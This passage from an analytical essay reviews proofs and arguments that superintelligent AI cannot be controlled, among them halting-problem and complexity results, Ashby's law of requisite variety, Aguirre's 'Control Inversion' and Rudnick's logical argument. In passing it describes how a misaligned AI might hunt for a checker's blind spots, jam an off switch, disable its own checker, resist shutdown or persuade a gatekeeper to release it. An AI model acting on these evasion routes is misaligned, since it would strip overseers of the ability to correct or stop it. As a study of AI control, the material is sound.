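A proof that nobody can control a superintelligence would make these probabilities unnecessary. Alfonseca and colleagues published the best-known attempt in 2021 in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They argue that no program can check every possible program for harm, and that a superintelligence would be so general that checking it would amount to checking every possible program. Their proof is only a few lines long because it builds on two older theorems about the limits of computers.

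### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, there is no such number. Nobody has proved this, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop. Running it may not settle the question, because a program that is still going after a thousand years could stop a minute later.

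The halting problem is to find a single method that can always determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. In outline, suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a program C that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. C then loops forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it wouldn't. When C is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H gets this case wrong, which contradicts the assumption that H always works.

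Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every input. Many individual cases are still easy. For example, a program that adds two numbers and prints the result will clearly stop.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result about stopping to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it correctly recognises prime numbers, or whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't apply to how a program is written, so a simple test can check whether its text is longer than a hundred lines. But the theorem does apply to safety, because safety depends on what a program does.

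### The proof, step by step

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. They write R for the machine's program and D for its input, which is the state of the world. The function Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the run if Harm returns TRUE and allows it if Harm returns FALSE. Control is easy to write once Harm exists, so the proof concerns Harm. Harm must be computed in isolation, because the test would be useless if running it could cause the harm it is meant to predict.

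1. Suppose that Harm gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Take any Turing machine T and any input I. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. It has no contact with the outside world, so running T on I cannot hurt anyone.
3. Write a program called HaltHarm(T, I) with two lines. The first line runs T on I. The second runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
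4. The computer gets to the second line only if the first one finishes. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm, with the pair (T, I) as input. The result is TRUE exactly when T halts on I.
6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

If T is the Goldbach program, for example, HaltHarm searches for a counterexample to the conjecture and hurts someone if it finds one. To classify this program correctly, Harm would have to settle a question that has been open for more than 280 years, and it would have to do the same for every other question of this kind.

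A sensible operator would not wait for the answer, because the second line of HaltHarm is an attack on people and an inspector could reject the program just for containing it. This would not count as containment in the proof, because Control must also allow every program that turns out to be harmless, including a HaltHarm that never reaches its second line. The theorem rules out a perfect sorting of all programs into harmful and harmless, but it doesn't rule out a cautious inspector who turns away many harmless ones.

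The proof so far is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives. They also assume that D includes every input such a machine could take, and that R's programming language contains at least one operation that harms humans. These assumptions matter because the halting problem is undecidable even for one fixed universal machine, as long as its input can be anything. Harm would therefore fail even for a single AI that ran whatever program it came across and then did harm if that program finished.

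However, an AI that can run any program does not have to act on the result. A web browser runs programs written by strangers but restricts what they can access. An AI could simulate any program under similar restrictions without carrying out the harmful operation. The proof applies only if the simulated programs can also determine what the AI does in the world, which is a much stronger condition than being able to run any program.

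Alfonseca and colleagues also argue from Rice's theorem that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because whether a program is superintelligent is undecidable too. This inference is weak, because people can recognise a property in a particular program without having a general test for it. No general test exists for whether a program plays good chess, for example, but people could tell that one did when it beat the world champion.

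### All programs and particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but denies that it makes safe AI impossible. Rice showed that no procedure can decide a property for every possible program, but engineers want to know about the particular program they are working on. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

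The reply also questions the assumption about simulation. Engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as part of its own operation, and CSER sees no reason why an AI would need to do this to surpass people at all the tasks they routinely face. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER responds that nobody calls people unpredictable in principle, even though they have this ability. People choose which procedures to carry out, and they have reasons for their choices.

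Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, and that engineers use it in areas such as train scheduling, but they consider those classes too narrow for a superintelligence. In their view, a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change will need powerful sensors, a programming language that can express any computation, and the state of the world as its input. They argue that these needs rule out the available verification methods.

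The point about programming languages is mistaken, because people can write predictable programs even in a language that also permits unpredictable ones. Engineers wrote seL4, the core of an operating system, mostly in C, which can express any program, and proved that it meets its specification. The point about the state of the world is much stronger. The seL4 proof covers only what happens inside a computer, where the rules are known exactly. To prove that an AI's plan for stopping an epidemic will harm nobody, people would need accurate models of the disease and of human society, as well as a definition of harm. This difficulty has little to do with undecidability, since it would remain even if computers could solve the halting problem. Some research programmes are trying to supply such models and definitions.

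Alfonseca and colleagues also use busy beavers to illustrate how hard particular cases can be. A busy beaver is the simple Turing machine that, among all those of its size that eventually stop, leaves the most symbols on its tape. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2021 the best five-state machine known wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to prove that about 40 others never stop. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that inspecting a superintelligence would be harder still. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the open cases and proved that the 2021 record holder is the five-state busy beaver. The proof supports CSER in principle, because it solved a particular case of an undecidable problem. But it came 35 years after the discovery of the machine, which is far simpler than any AI system, and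 nobody can yet solve the six-state case.

Alfonseca and colleagues explain that a method for busy beavers can exist for any given size, but it must become more complex without limit as the machines grow. Hasan (2026) makes a related argument about AI in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. According to Hasan's theorem, a fixed verifier that never approves a system that breaks the rules cannot certify all the systems that follow them once their complexity is high enough, however much computing power the verifier has. Hasan recommends instead that each system come with its own proof of correctness. The limit would still apply, because a fixed method of checking proofs is itself a fixed verifier, and some safe systems would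 have no proof that it accepts. But developers who can choose which system to build can avoid those systems.

### Machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no test can establish whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. Their proof resembles Turing's and uses an AI that contains a copy of the test, runs it on itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicted. They conclude that safety should come from the way developers build an AI, because nobody can reliably add it to a finished system of unknown design. A later version of the paper appeared in 2025 in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*.

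Developers would start from a small set of components and operations that they have proved to be safe, and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. This would yield infinitely many AI systems that are safe by construction. Many other systems would be safe without anyone being able to prove it, but people would not have to use them.

They add that the AI must always stop within a limited number of steps. Alfonseca and colleagues' contradiction depends on a T that might run forever. If every program has to stop within a million steps, Harm can run T in isolation for a million steps and check whether HaltHarm would reach its second line. Requiring an AI to stop is also a much milder restriction than limiting it to train schedules. Standard neural networks pass their input through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass always finishes.

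If the network's input consists of L yes-or-no values, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a checker could in principle try them all. Suppose a neural network controls a valve in a chemical plant and receives 300 such values from its sensors. It has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible inputs. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 2 × 10^72 seconds, while the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Whether the valve ever opens too far is decidable, but nobody could find out by trying every input.

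The engineers could answer it by changing the design. If the valve must never open more than halfway, they can add a final step that compares the opening chosen by the network with 50% and passes on the smaller number. That number can't exceed 50%, so the valve never opens more than halfway, whatever the sensors read and whatever the network computes. This argument covers all 2 × 10^90 cases and would also cover a much larger network. But the engineers must know in advance that an opening of 50% or less is always safe. If an emergency called for opening the valve fully to release pressure, the limit would prevent that, and the plant might explode even though the proof still held.

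Melo and colleagues generalise this final step. In their design, a judge function checks each of the AI's outputs along with the input that produced it. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a harmless one that the judge is known to accept. The whole system is therefore aligned by definition, but only by the judge's standard. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. Separating helpful advice from harmful advice is harder than setting a limit on a valve, because there is no comparable formula for it.

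A suitable judge may also take too long to run. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2026 conference paper by Sarah Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also identified settings in which filtering the outputs takes too much computation. Their results rule out a filter that is fast and reliable for every model, but they concern specially constructed models and don't show that every filter fails.

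AI agents pose another difficulty because they run a language model in a loop, feeding the results of one step into the next. The judge may approve every output even though the sequence as a whole does harm, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest keeping the number of final states to about 32 so that human specialists can examine each one. Forcing the agent to stop makes the question of whether it is aligned decidable, but they concede that an AI that always stops need not be aligned, and that a penalty for running too long would limit what the agent can do.

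### From "undecidable" to "too costly"

Every real computer has a finite memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem does not arise for it. Such a machine has only finitely many states, and an observer with enough time could follow it until it either stopped or repeated a state. Several papers since 2025 therefore argue that checking would take too much time or memory, rather than that it is impossible. They rely on complexity theory, which studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

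Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) starts from a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Agarwal also applies Rice's theorem to AI systems that can carry out any computation, but concedes that the language models in use strictly cannot, because they handle a limited amount of text with limited numerical precision. Only the argument from NP-hardness applies to these models.

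In a preprint, the independent researcher Agarwal concludes that no checker can have all three of these properties: it rejects every unsafe system, accepts every safe one, and does both quickly for every system. Existing methods show that a checker can have any two of them.

| Checker | Rejects every unsafe system | Accepts every safe system | Always fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solvers, such as Marabou | Yes | Yes | No |
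| Tools that calculate limits on the output, such as α-β-CROWN | Yes | No | Yes |
| A rubber stamp that accepts everything | No | Yes | Yes |

Even the methods in the first two rows are narrow in scope. The exact solvers handle simple specifications on networks of limited size, and α-β-CROWN certifies behaviour only for a limited range of inputs. The second row is the natural choice for a dangerous AI, because its methods err only by rejecting safe systems. Whether those errors are tolerable depends on how many useful systems pass.

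One of Agarwal's two main arguments applies only to checkers that rely on testing, though the paper suggests it applies more widely. Agarwal argues that a checker with limited time can test only finitely many inputs, and that some unsafe system will give the same answers as a safe one on all of them. Agarwal's example is a program that outputs 1 if a number between 0 and 1 is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The program counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Two programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a checker that tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 cannot tell them apart. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but a checker that can read the program will see the threshold at once. Agarwal mentions in the introduction that a proof can show a sorting program to be correct for every list, although there are infinitely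 many. The limit on testing therefore doesn't apply to proofs, whose difficulty depends on how hard a particular network is to analyse.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that checking an AI's safety is coNP-complete, even if people tolerate some error. This means that a harmful input is easy to confirm once found, but showing that none exists may require going through an astronomical number of possibilities. Yao assumes that the type of AI being checked can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs, and that a safe AI must not cause a catastrophe on any input. Yao also assumes that society tolerates less risk as the possible damage grows. A common rule in risk analysis is that an accident that could kill a thousand times as many people must be at least a thousand times rarer. If an AI's capacity for damage grew without limit, the acceptable error rate would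 shrink towards zero.

This result applies to the hardest systems of a given type, much as Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem applies to the whole set of programs. A type of network that can represent any pattern can represent some that are very hard to check, but developers might train or design a network that is easier to check. Yao nevertheless concludes that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical" in the engineering sense, because engineers have to list every way a safety-critical system can fail. The valve controller is a small counterexample, since it contains a neural network and the limit on the valve's opening holds without any such list. Yao's paper is a preprint, and a computer check of its core theorems was still in progress when it appeared.

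### Systems that change themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint from June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita replies directly to Melo and colleagues, but grants that people can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe by searching through everything it could do. In the worst case this search is PSPACE-hard, a class of problems that complexity theorists believe to be even harder than the NP-hard problems Agarwal discusses. Chess is also finite, so perfect play exists in principle, but no computer could find it by working through all of the roughly 10^44 positions.

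The larger obstacle in the paper is that a self-improving AI keeps changing. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every property expressible in a standard logical language, whether that property holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if people could check each finite system separately, no procedure could guarantee safety across all the systems an AI might turn itself into. Here too, the theorem rules out a general procedure but leaves individual proofs possible. For example, the argument about the valve applies to every network that engineers might connect to it, as long as the final step stays in place. An AI that could rewrite its own code might remove that step, so the guarantee would have to cover the rewriting too.

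A further theorem in the paper addresses rewriting. It does not establish Gumbau Mezquita's inference that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next change, and that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can therefore have a lasting certificate. In the paper's example, a system counts as safe if it answers every input, and a modification deletes every answer except the one for the input 0. Anyone who knows that the system is safe now can predict that it will be unsafe after the change. The undecidable part is whether the system was safe to begin with. Surely nobody can predict the effect of some other modifications in general, but the theorem's conditions do not single them out.

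The conclusion also depends on allowing the AI to make any modification to itself. Developers could instead require a proof of safety before each change takes effect. The AI would then have to give up improvements that it could not prove safe, and Gumbau Mezquita lists this among the ways to trade generality for safety. The restriction is a real disadvantage, especially against a competitor that does not accept the same limit, but it falls far short of showing that control is impossible.

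Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, reviews several of these results in a preprint position paper and describes their scope. They make it unlikely that anyone will find a general procedure for certifying AI that operates under open-ended conditions, where rare and difficult cases count as much as typical ones. They don't imply that every restricted system or every property is hard to check.

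### The cost of agreeing on values

The results so far assume that somebody has defined what a safe AI should do. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, peer-reviewed for the major AI conference AAAI-26, Nayebi (2026) calculates how much communication it takes to reach such a definition. In Nayebi's model, N agents, some human and some artificial, have to agree on M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each agent starts with its own beliefs and partial information. The agents exchange messages until, for every objective, the values that any two of them expect differ by at most a small amount ε. The chance of failing on an objective must stay below a small number δ.

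Nayebi proves that in some situations any way of communicating requires a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to M × N² × log(1/ε), where M is the number of objectives, N is the number of agents and ε is the allowed error. This holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Going from 5 objectives and 10 agents to 50 objectives and 100 agents multiplies this minimum by a thousand. Greater precision adds comparatively few bits, because the logarithm grows slowly.

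Agreement is always possible in this model. Nayebi gives a procedure that needs at most a constant multiple of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the largest number of situations that can arise in any one task. If 300 yes-or-no facts describe a task, D is about 2 × 10^90, so the upper limit is finite but useless in practice. Nayebi also shows that the communication needed in the worst case grows with D for a restricted class of procedures, in which the agents revise their beliefs gradually and first establish a shared starting point. Other procedures might avoid this growth.

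Nayebi infers that giving AI all human values is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a short list. The paper likewise argues that if there are very many situations and only a limited number of training examples, rare but very harmful situations will get too little attention, and the AI will find ways to score well without doing what people want. Nayebi therefore advises concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety rather than spreading it evenly.

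These bounds count against an ambitious version of alignment. They are less relevant to keeping an AI from taking power, because "accept correction and do not disable your controls" is a short list. The model also measures only the difficulty of reaching agreement, and a superintelligence could understand perfectly what people want and still pursue something else. Nayebi deliberately leaves out such strategic behaviour to show that the difficulty arises even in the best case.

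### A thousand errors in a trillion actions

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods have made progress on other undecidable problems. They write that the best case for containment is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. How serious this is depends on how many decisions are made and how much damage a single error can do.

Suppose a superintelligence takes a trillion actions and its checker lets through one harmful action per billion, or 1,000 in total. That would be an excellent record if the errors were separate and repairable, like mistaken payments that a bank can reverse, but hopeless if each one could permanently end human control. Assuming the errors are independent, the chance of getting through all trillion actions without one is about e^-1000, which is practically zero. To keep the total risk below 1%, the checker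 would have to be 100,000 times better, missing no more than one in 10^14. Großmann adds that a single failure can spread if an AI copies itself, and that competition may favour systems that behave less safely over time.

Most actions, however, could not be fatal. If only one action in a million could end human control, a trillion actions include a million dangerous ones, and at the same error rate the expected number of fatal errors falls to 0.001. A second, independent safeguard that misses one harmful action in a thousand reduces that number to 0.000001. Engineers often build reliable systems from imperfect parts this way, and the example is also a good reason to apply the principle of least privilege. A single error becomes fatal when the harm is irreversible and nothing else prevents it, for example if the checker approves an action that allows the AI to disable the checker.

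A checker that blocks everything it cannot prove harmless, like the cautious inspector who rejects HaltHarm on sight, errs only by refusing something safe. The theorems therefore don't force anyone to accept even a tiny rate of fatal errors, provided that people can define harm and accept the loss of useful actions. The problem becomes unsolvable when people demand that a safe AI also never refuse a safe action.

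The calculation also treats the errors as random, but a misaligned superintelligence would search for them, as a cryptographer's opponent would. If it found one harmful action that the checker approves, it could choose that action first, and an average of one miss in a billion would offer no protection. Two safeguards would also not be independent if the AI could find a plan that defeats both. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people already run billions of programs without proof that a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, and are confident in practice that it won't. They say that computability theory cannot be used to determine whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Unlike an ordinary app, a misaligned superintelligence would look for the one case that its checker gets wrong, and its success would depend on its own abilities and those of the checker's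 designers.

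## The argument that a weaker mind cannot control a stronger one

An AI might outwit people even if they had a computer that could settle every undecidable question. Yampolskiy believes that a large enough gap in intelligence makes control impossible. The most sweeping form of his conclusion, given in von Wendt and Ellen's summary of his 2022 paper, is that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. He means that people could not find a safe design even if they searched every possible one, because "no such design is possible".

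### Four kinds of control and an impossible order

Yampolskiy places the four types of control from his self-driving car example on a scale from explicit through implicit and aligned to delegated control. Under explicit control people make every decision, including the mistaken ones, while under delegated control the AI decides everything. He claims that no point on the scale gives people both safety and control with complete certainty. An earlier version of the paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), concludes that no definition of control is both safe and desirable.

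Yampolskiy's argument against explicit control is a paradox. Someone gives an explicitly controlled AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order. He modelled this on the sentence "This sentence is false" and on Kurt Gödel's proof that some true statements of arithmetic cannot be proved. He distinguishes it from an order to draw a four-sided triangle, which an AI cannot carry out, whereas carrying out "Disobey!" would itself break the order.

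The paradox shows that no machine can obey every order, but very little follows from this. Gödel's theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving that 2 + 2 = 4, and an AI that cannot obey "Disobey!" may still obey "Shut down." Its designers could have it report a contradictory order and wait, as a calculator displays an error when someone divides by zero. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) distinguishes instruction, or telling an AI what to do, from control, which includes regaining command of a situation after instruction has failed. Unplugging the machine overrides any instruction, so an operator who has just given a contradictory order can still cut the power.

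Two other arguments give better reasons to doubt that a shutdown would succeed. In an essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and Yampolskiy argue that a superintelligence would exist in many copies in the cloud, so people would not know what to unplug, and that it would anticipate every attempt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an obstacle that could arise even if the AI did not resist. An organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it. Both difficulties depend partly on how people deploy the AI. If it runs only on one guarded machine, and hospitals and other essential services don't rely on it, people know which machine to unplug and can do so without interrupting those services.

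### Trading safety for control

At the delegated end of the scale, Yampolskiy considers the proposal that an AI should do what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster. The AI would serve the wishes of this improved humanity, and people today might find those wishes abhorrent. The improved humanity might even decide that having children is wrong, and die out. Yampolskiy also quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who imagines a benevolent superintelligence concluding that non-existence would be best for all future conscious beings, because nobody can suffer from not existing.

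A superintelligent adviser could share our values and still be useful, just as a doctor can share a patient's wish to be healthy and still give useful advice, because the doctor knows more about medicine. Yampolskiy is therefore wrong to add that the adviser must have different values from ours because one with the same values would be of little use. The worry about H10000000 is more serious, but it applies mainly to an AI that acts on people's hypothetical wishes without asking the people who exist. If those people could refuse, the AI would no longer have full control.

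That would put the arrangement somewhere in the middle of the scale, where Yampolskiy's argument is weakest. He says that implicit and aligned control trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either, and that people's control declines as an AI becomes more capable and autonomous. He draws this as a pair of curves but gives neither data nor a derivation for their shape. One reader of the summary by von Wendt and Ellen objected that it deals with two extremes and dismisses everything between them. Safety and control also do not always compete. For example, better brakes make a car both safer and easier to control.

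Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, more directly challenge the claim that no definition of control is both safe and desirable. They formally define "shutdown instructability", a version of corrigibility (an AI's acceptance of correction and shutdown), and prove that an AI with this property shuts down when it should, leaves people their autonomy and avoids harming its user. The proof shows that this combination is consistent, but not that anyone could build a superintelligence with the property, and Yampolskiy could still say that nobody can guarantee it with complete certainty.

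### Explaining, predicting and verifying

Hunt and Yampolskiy also argue that controlling an AI would require people to explain its choices, predict them, and verify that the explanations and predictions were right. They consider each of these abilities limited at best.

Yampolskiy has a short proof that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. The proof rules out only exact prediction of everything the AI decides. As with Stockfish's chess games and the valve in the chemical plant, people can be sure of something important about the result without predicting the details. Yampolskiy agrees that forecasts can still be better than chance. To stay in control, people mostly need to predict a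 few things, such as whether the AI will resist shutdown, but a deceptive AI would have the most reason to mislead them about those things.

Yampolskiy claims that for some decisions, no explanation can be both completely accurate and understandable to people. One of his arguments is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and other minds could have far more, so no human mind could fully represent such a mind. But people rarely need a full representation. A doctor can treat an infection without tracking every cell in the patient's body. A simplified explanation is dangerous only if it leaves out something important, and a scheming AI's plan might be among the details left out.

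The limits on general tests for safety also apply to verification, but Hunt and Yampolskiy object more broadly that even mathematical proofs and ordinary software give us only probabilistic confidence, which they consider unacceptable when so much is at stake. By that standard, people could never approve any technology capable of destroying them, however well they controlled it. This may be a good reason not to build a superintelligence, but it is an argument about acceptable risk and does not show that control is impossible.

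### Eight disturbances and two responses

A better mathematical argument comes from cybernetics. In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a heating system, which has to be powerful enough for a blizzard as well as for mild weather.

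A simple dial shows how the law works. The dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and some disturbance moves the pointer to one of them. An operator who can see the pointer wants it to end up in as few different places as possible, but has only two responses, to leave it alone or to move it back one step. The operator's best results look like this:

| Disturbance moves pointer to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
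|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Leave | Back | Leave | Back | Leave | Back | Leave | Back |
| Pointer ends at | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Four outcomes remain, and no strategy can leave fewer. Each response sends different starting positions to different final positions, so a final position can come from at most two starting positions, one for each response. Eight starting positions therefore lead to at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 final positions. To bring the pointer to 0 every time, the operator would need eight responses. In general, D disturbances and R responses of this kind leave at least D/R outcomes.

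Yampolskiy applies the law to superintelligence. Such a system would have to create new knowledge to cope with the nearly infinite possibilities of the real world, and he argues that people could not limit what it creates without also taking away the variety it needs. He also cites a related theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. People cannot model a superintelligence, so Yampolskiy concludes that they cannot regulate it.

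The usual reply is that a controller has to govern only the outcomes it cares about. Suppose the dial sets off an explosion if the pointer stays at 7, and nothing happens at the other positions. The operator then needs only one rule, which is to move the pointer back whenever it reaches 7. Seven possible outcomes remain, all harmless. Likewise, people don't have to decide which theorems a superintelligence proves or which drugs it invents, as long as they can keep it from seizing power. The same reply applies to Conant and Ashby's theorem, because people would need to model only the features of the AI that matter for preventing a takeover. Finding those features may still be very hard.

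Chin and colleagues define people as being in control if they can set goals they have a realistic chance of achieving, and then reliably achieve them. A farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook doesn't meet this definition, because they will still go hungry. The definition doesn't mention AI, so people might remain in control of what they care about, such as their food supply, without directing the AI. They could also lose control to an AI far below superintelligence if it disrupted enough of what they depend on.

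Ashby's arithmetic also assumes that the same response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, which is not true of an off switch. Suppose the operator gets a third response, a spring that returns the pointer to 0 from any position. That one response handles all eight disturbances. The limit on the valve likewise applies one rule to every possible input. People with a reliable off switch therefore don't need a separate response to every plan an AI might make.

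But a superintelligence that wanted to stay on would try to jam the spring, and people would need to counter each way of doing so. They would also have to use the switch. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will actually do. An operator who has an off switch but is afraid of the consequences of using it has only intrinsic variety. Responses also have to come in time. A thermostat that measured the temperature once a year could not keep a room warm, however powerful the heater.

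### Control Inversion

Speed is central to the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Control Inversion*, which argues that superintelligent AI would take power away from its makers instead of giving them more. He asks readers to imagine a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of her rapidly growing company. During her 40-hour week, the company gets through 2,000 hours, about a working year for each employee, so anything she learns on Monday is long out of date by Friday. She can lose control of the company even if her staff are loyal, and she has even less control if their goals drift away from hers.

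Aguirre says that for humans to have meaningful control of a system, they must be able to understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three arguments that such control is essentially unattainable with a superintelligence.

Aguirre first argues that control is adversarial by nature. It sets people against an AI that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and he expects the AI to overcome whatever constraints they start with. This is a serious worry if the AI is trying to escape. But a stronger chess player can lose if the opponent starts with enough extra pieces, so the initial constraints matter more than Aguirre allows. The argument also assumes that the AI has some reason to resist.

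In his second argument, he drops that assumption. He thinks the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make human control impossible or meaningless even if the superintelligence were perfectly aligned. The chief executive could approve every decision without being able to judge any of them. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, similarly argues that people would find it difficult to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them. This is a good argument that people could not understand the system or override its decisions wisely. It is a weaker argument that they could not shut it down in an emergency, because people can press a button without understanding what they are stopping, provided they notice something is wrong. And if the alignment were perfect, losing control might do people no harm.

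The third argument is about competition. Companies and countries are racing each other, firms save money by delegating more decisions to AI, and AI systems might spread on their own. Aguirre expects these pressures to undermine any strong controls engineers devise. This is a prediction about how people will behave, and different laws or incentives could make it false.

Aguirre grants that there might in theory be a technical route to a controlled superintelligence, through formally verified systems that developers build with extreme care and make more capable only gradually. He thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities. He warns the companies in the race that the first to develop a superintelligence would not keep control of it for long, and that winning would only settle which of them introduced an uncontrollable power into the world. That warning would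 hold even if such a route exists, as long as nobody takes it.

### No possible world

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, makes a much stronger claim, that a superintelligence under human control is as impossible as a married bachelor. No possible world contains one, so nobody needs to investigate the actual world to find out. His argument has ten steps, but its core is short:

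1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
2. If people solve the control problem, at least one human can limit what the superintelligence does.
3. Anyone who can limit what a superintelligence does is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. At least one human would therefore be as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether limiting a superintelligence really requires equal intelligence. Rudnick discusses an apparent counterexample, the fungus *Ophiocordyceps*. It has no brain, but it can make an infected ant bite down on a leaf high up in a tree, where the fungus grows out of the ant's body and infects more ants. It controls the ant's muscles without changing what the ant wants. Rudnick replies that his premise covers only superintelligences,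 and suggests that above some threshold of intelligence, only an equal or greater mind can impose limits. He admits that he does not know why this should be so, which leaves an argument that was supposed to follow from definitions alone resting on an unexplained guess.

Rudnick supports the guess with two examples. In his AI-box experiment, Yudkowsky played an AI that could communicate with a human gatekeeper only by text, and the gatekeeper would receive $10 for keeping him confined. Yudkowsky talked his way out in both games that Rudnick mentions, without revealing how. Yudkowsky's *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008) reports three more games for higher stakes, of which he won the first and lost the other two. The games show that a gatekeeper can fail, and a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky. But they are evidence only against giving one person the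 power to open the box.

Rudnick's other example is AlphaZero, a later version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. He says a person could beat it only by cheating, for instance by taking days over each move while AlphaZero had minutes, or by using a stronger computer. He then argues that the contest for control has no rules except the laws of physics. But those laws permit both kinds of cheating. People could slow an AI down, give it little information or use other machines against it, so the comparison with a fair game of chess fails.

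Rudnick also considers two ways a less intelligent designer might control a more intelligent AI. First, people could give an AI a goal while it was still weak, and it might keep this goal as it improved itself. Yudkowsky and Bostrom illustrate this with Gandhi, who would refuse to press a button that would make him willing to kill, because he does not want anyone to die. Second, a superintelligence might consent to a limit. Rudnick answers that neither would be "significant" control, which has to last as long as the AI does. Gandhi's values could change after a brain injury, a cosmic ray could flip a bit in the AI's memory, and an AI could withdraw its consent.

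This standard is too strict for Rudnick's own argument. He thinks an even more intelligent machine could control a superintelligence, but a cosmic ray could strike that machine too. And if a limit only has to last, not be guaranteed to last, then in some possible worlds the AI's goal happens to survive. In others, a superintelligence runs on a single computer with no network connection, and a guard of ordinary intelligence destroys the computer before the AI can act. Such worlds may be unlike ours, but a claim about every possible world has to cover them.

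### The designer's advantage

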